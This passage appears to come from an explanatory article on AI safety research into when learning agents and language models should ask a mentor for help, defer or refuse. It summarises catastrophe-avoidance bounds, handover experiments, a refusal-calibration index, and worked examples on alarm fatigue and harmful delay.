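The probability that the guarantee holds is at least 1 − (1 − β)/q, where q is the imagined model's initial probability. If q is 0.001, the bound is negative when β is 0.95, so it provides no assurance. Raising β to 0.99999 raises the bound to 99%.

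The result requires that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, and the models must be able to compute whether the event has occurred. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models. The agent is also cautious about beneficial events that have never happened, unless the mentor causes them first.

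### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Small risks add up for an agent that acts many times. If each action has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one is about 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore measures an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

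They first prove that, without further restrictions, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes enough of them that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

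The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in a standard sense. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor in the past.
2. The agent looks for the nearest stored input on which the mentor chose that action.
3. If this input is farther away than a set limit, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

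The agent also asks at random steps so that the learning method keeps getting feedback. As the number of steps grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks approaches zero.

This guarantee assumes local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action was right for one input, the added risk of using it on another input is at most proportional to the distance between the two. If the limit is 0.1 per unit of distance, for example, copying the action from an input 0.02 away adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

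Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector's score could serve as the distance. The guarantee would then hold only if the score separated inputs that call for different actions, which it cannot do if the encoder does not represent the difference, as with canards. A designer would also need a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues say that if no such mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application.

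A sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so doing as well as possible after a disaster doesn't count as success if the mentor would have avoided the disaster. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks for help less and less often.

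This can take an extremely long time. For inputs with n dimensions, the bound on the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. The sequel also states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that relying on perfect distances is like requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which remains an open problem.

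### Experiments on asking and refusing

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested when simulated agents should hand control to an expert. Its 19 environments included grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Each agent had learned an easier or different version of its task and had never worked with the expert. At every step, the agent could act or let the expert act, and each step the expert took reduced the agent's score.

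None of the 23 methods tested for deciding when to defer came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Deferring at random, with a probability chosen in advance, was among the stronger methods. In 10 environments, scores computed from the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a detector that flags inputs far from the centre of the familiar ones. In these tests, measuring the agent's uncertainty about its next action was often more useful than recognising an unusual input.

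Danesh and colleagues also trained some handover policies directly on the test tasks with the real expert, to estimate how much better a policy could be. These policies brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15, they did better when they received the raw observation as well as, or instead of, the agent's own features and action probabilities. This suggests that an agent trained only to act may not learn features that show when it needs help. But the experts were other programs and each handover step carried a fixed penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure how well handover would work with people.

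For language models, the equivalent test is whether they refuse the questions they would get wrong. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and it refuses 20. If it would have got all 20 wrong, its accuracy on the other 80 is 75%. If it refuses at random, its accuracy stays at about 60%, and it withholds about 12 correct answers.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. The researchers first let the model refuse, then make it answer the questions it refused, and estimate the correlation from the two sets of results. They tested 16 models on five datasets.

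The index is meant to separate good judgement from general caution. In one test, Pan and colleagues prompted five models to refuse more or less often. On average, the refusal rate changed by 98% on their normalised scale and the index by only 7%, though for one model the index changed by 42%. They also found that accurate models could still be unreliable at refusing, and that a model's family predicted its index better than its size did. A default refusal, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, helps only if the model overrides it on the right questions.

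### Alarm fatigue and harmful delay

In the worked example, 495 of the 547 alarms are false. A person who receives so many false alarms may start approving the system's answers without checking them. At a loss of 50c, the alarms are worth following only if the person prevents the loss in at least 21% of the cases where an alarm is correct. A higher alarm threshold would miss more novel inputs, but it could still reduce the total loss if the person then checked each case more carefully.

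Most methods for learning to defer assume that the expert's reliability stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) describes a system that predicts the expert's current reliability from a record of their recent successes and errors. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, this improved performance when reliability changed over time. The system can send fewer cases to a tired expert, but a novel input may still need attention when nobody reliable is available.

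Deferring can also cause harm directly. A self-driving car that hands control to an inattentive passenger may crash before the passenger can react. Franc and colleagues' rule can account for this through the loss assigned to deferring on a novel input. Suppose the loss is 50 for acting on a novel input, 1 for deferring on a familiar one, and 45 for deferring on a novel one because of the delay. After an alarm in the worked example, the odds of novelty are about 0.105. Per familiar input, deferring then avoids an expected loss of (50 − 45) × 0.105 = 0.53 but adds a loss of 1, so the car should act despite the alarm.

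If deferring on a novel input would do more harm than acting on it, the car should not hand over control, even if the input is certainly novel. But if the car has a safe fallback, such as slowing down or pulling over while it waits for help, the delay does less harm, and a weaker novelty signal can justify deferring.
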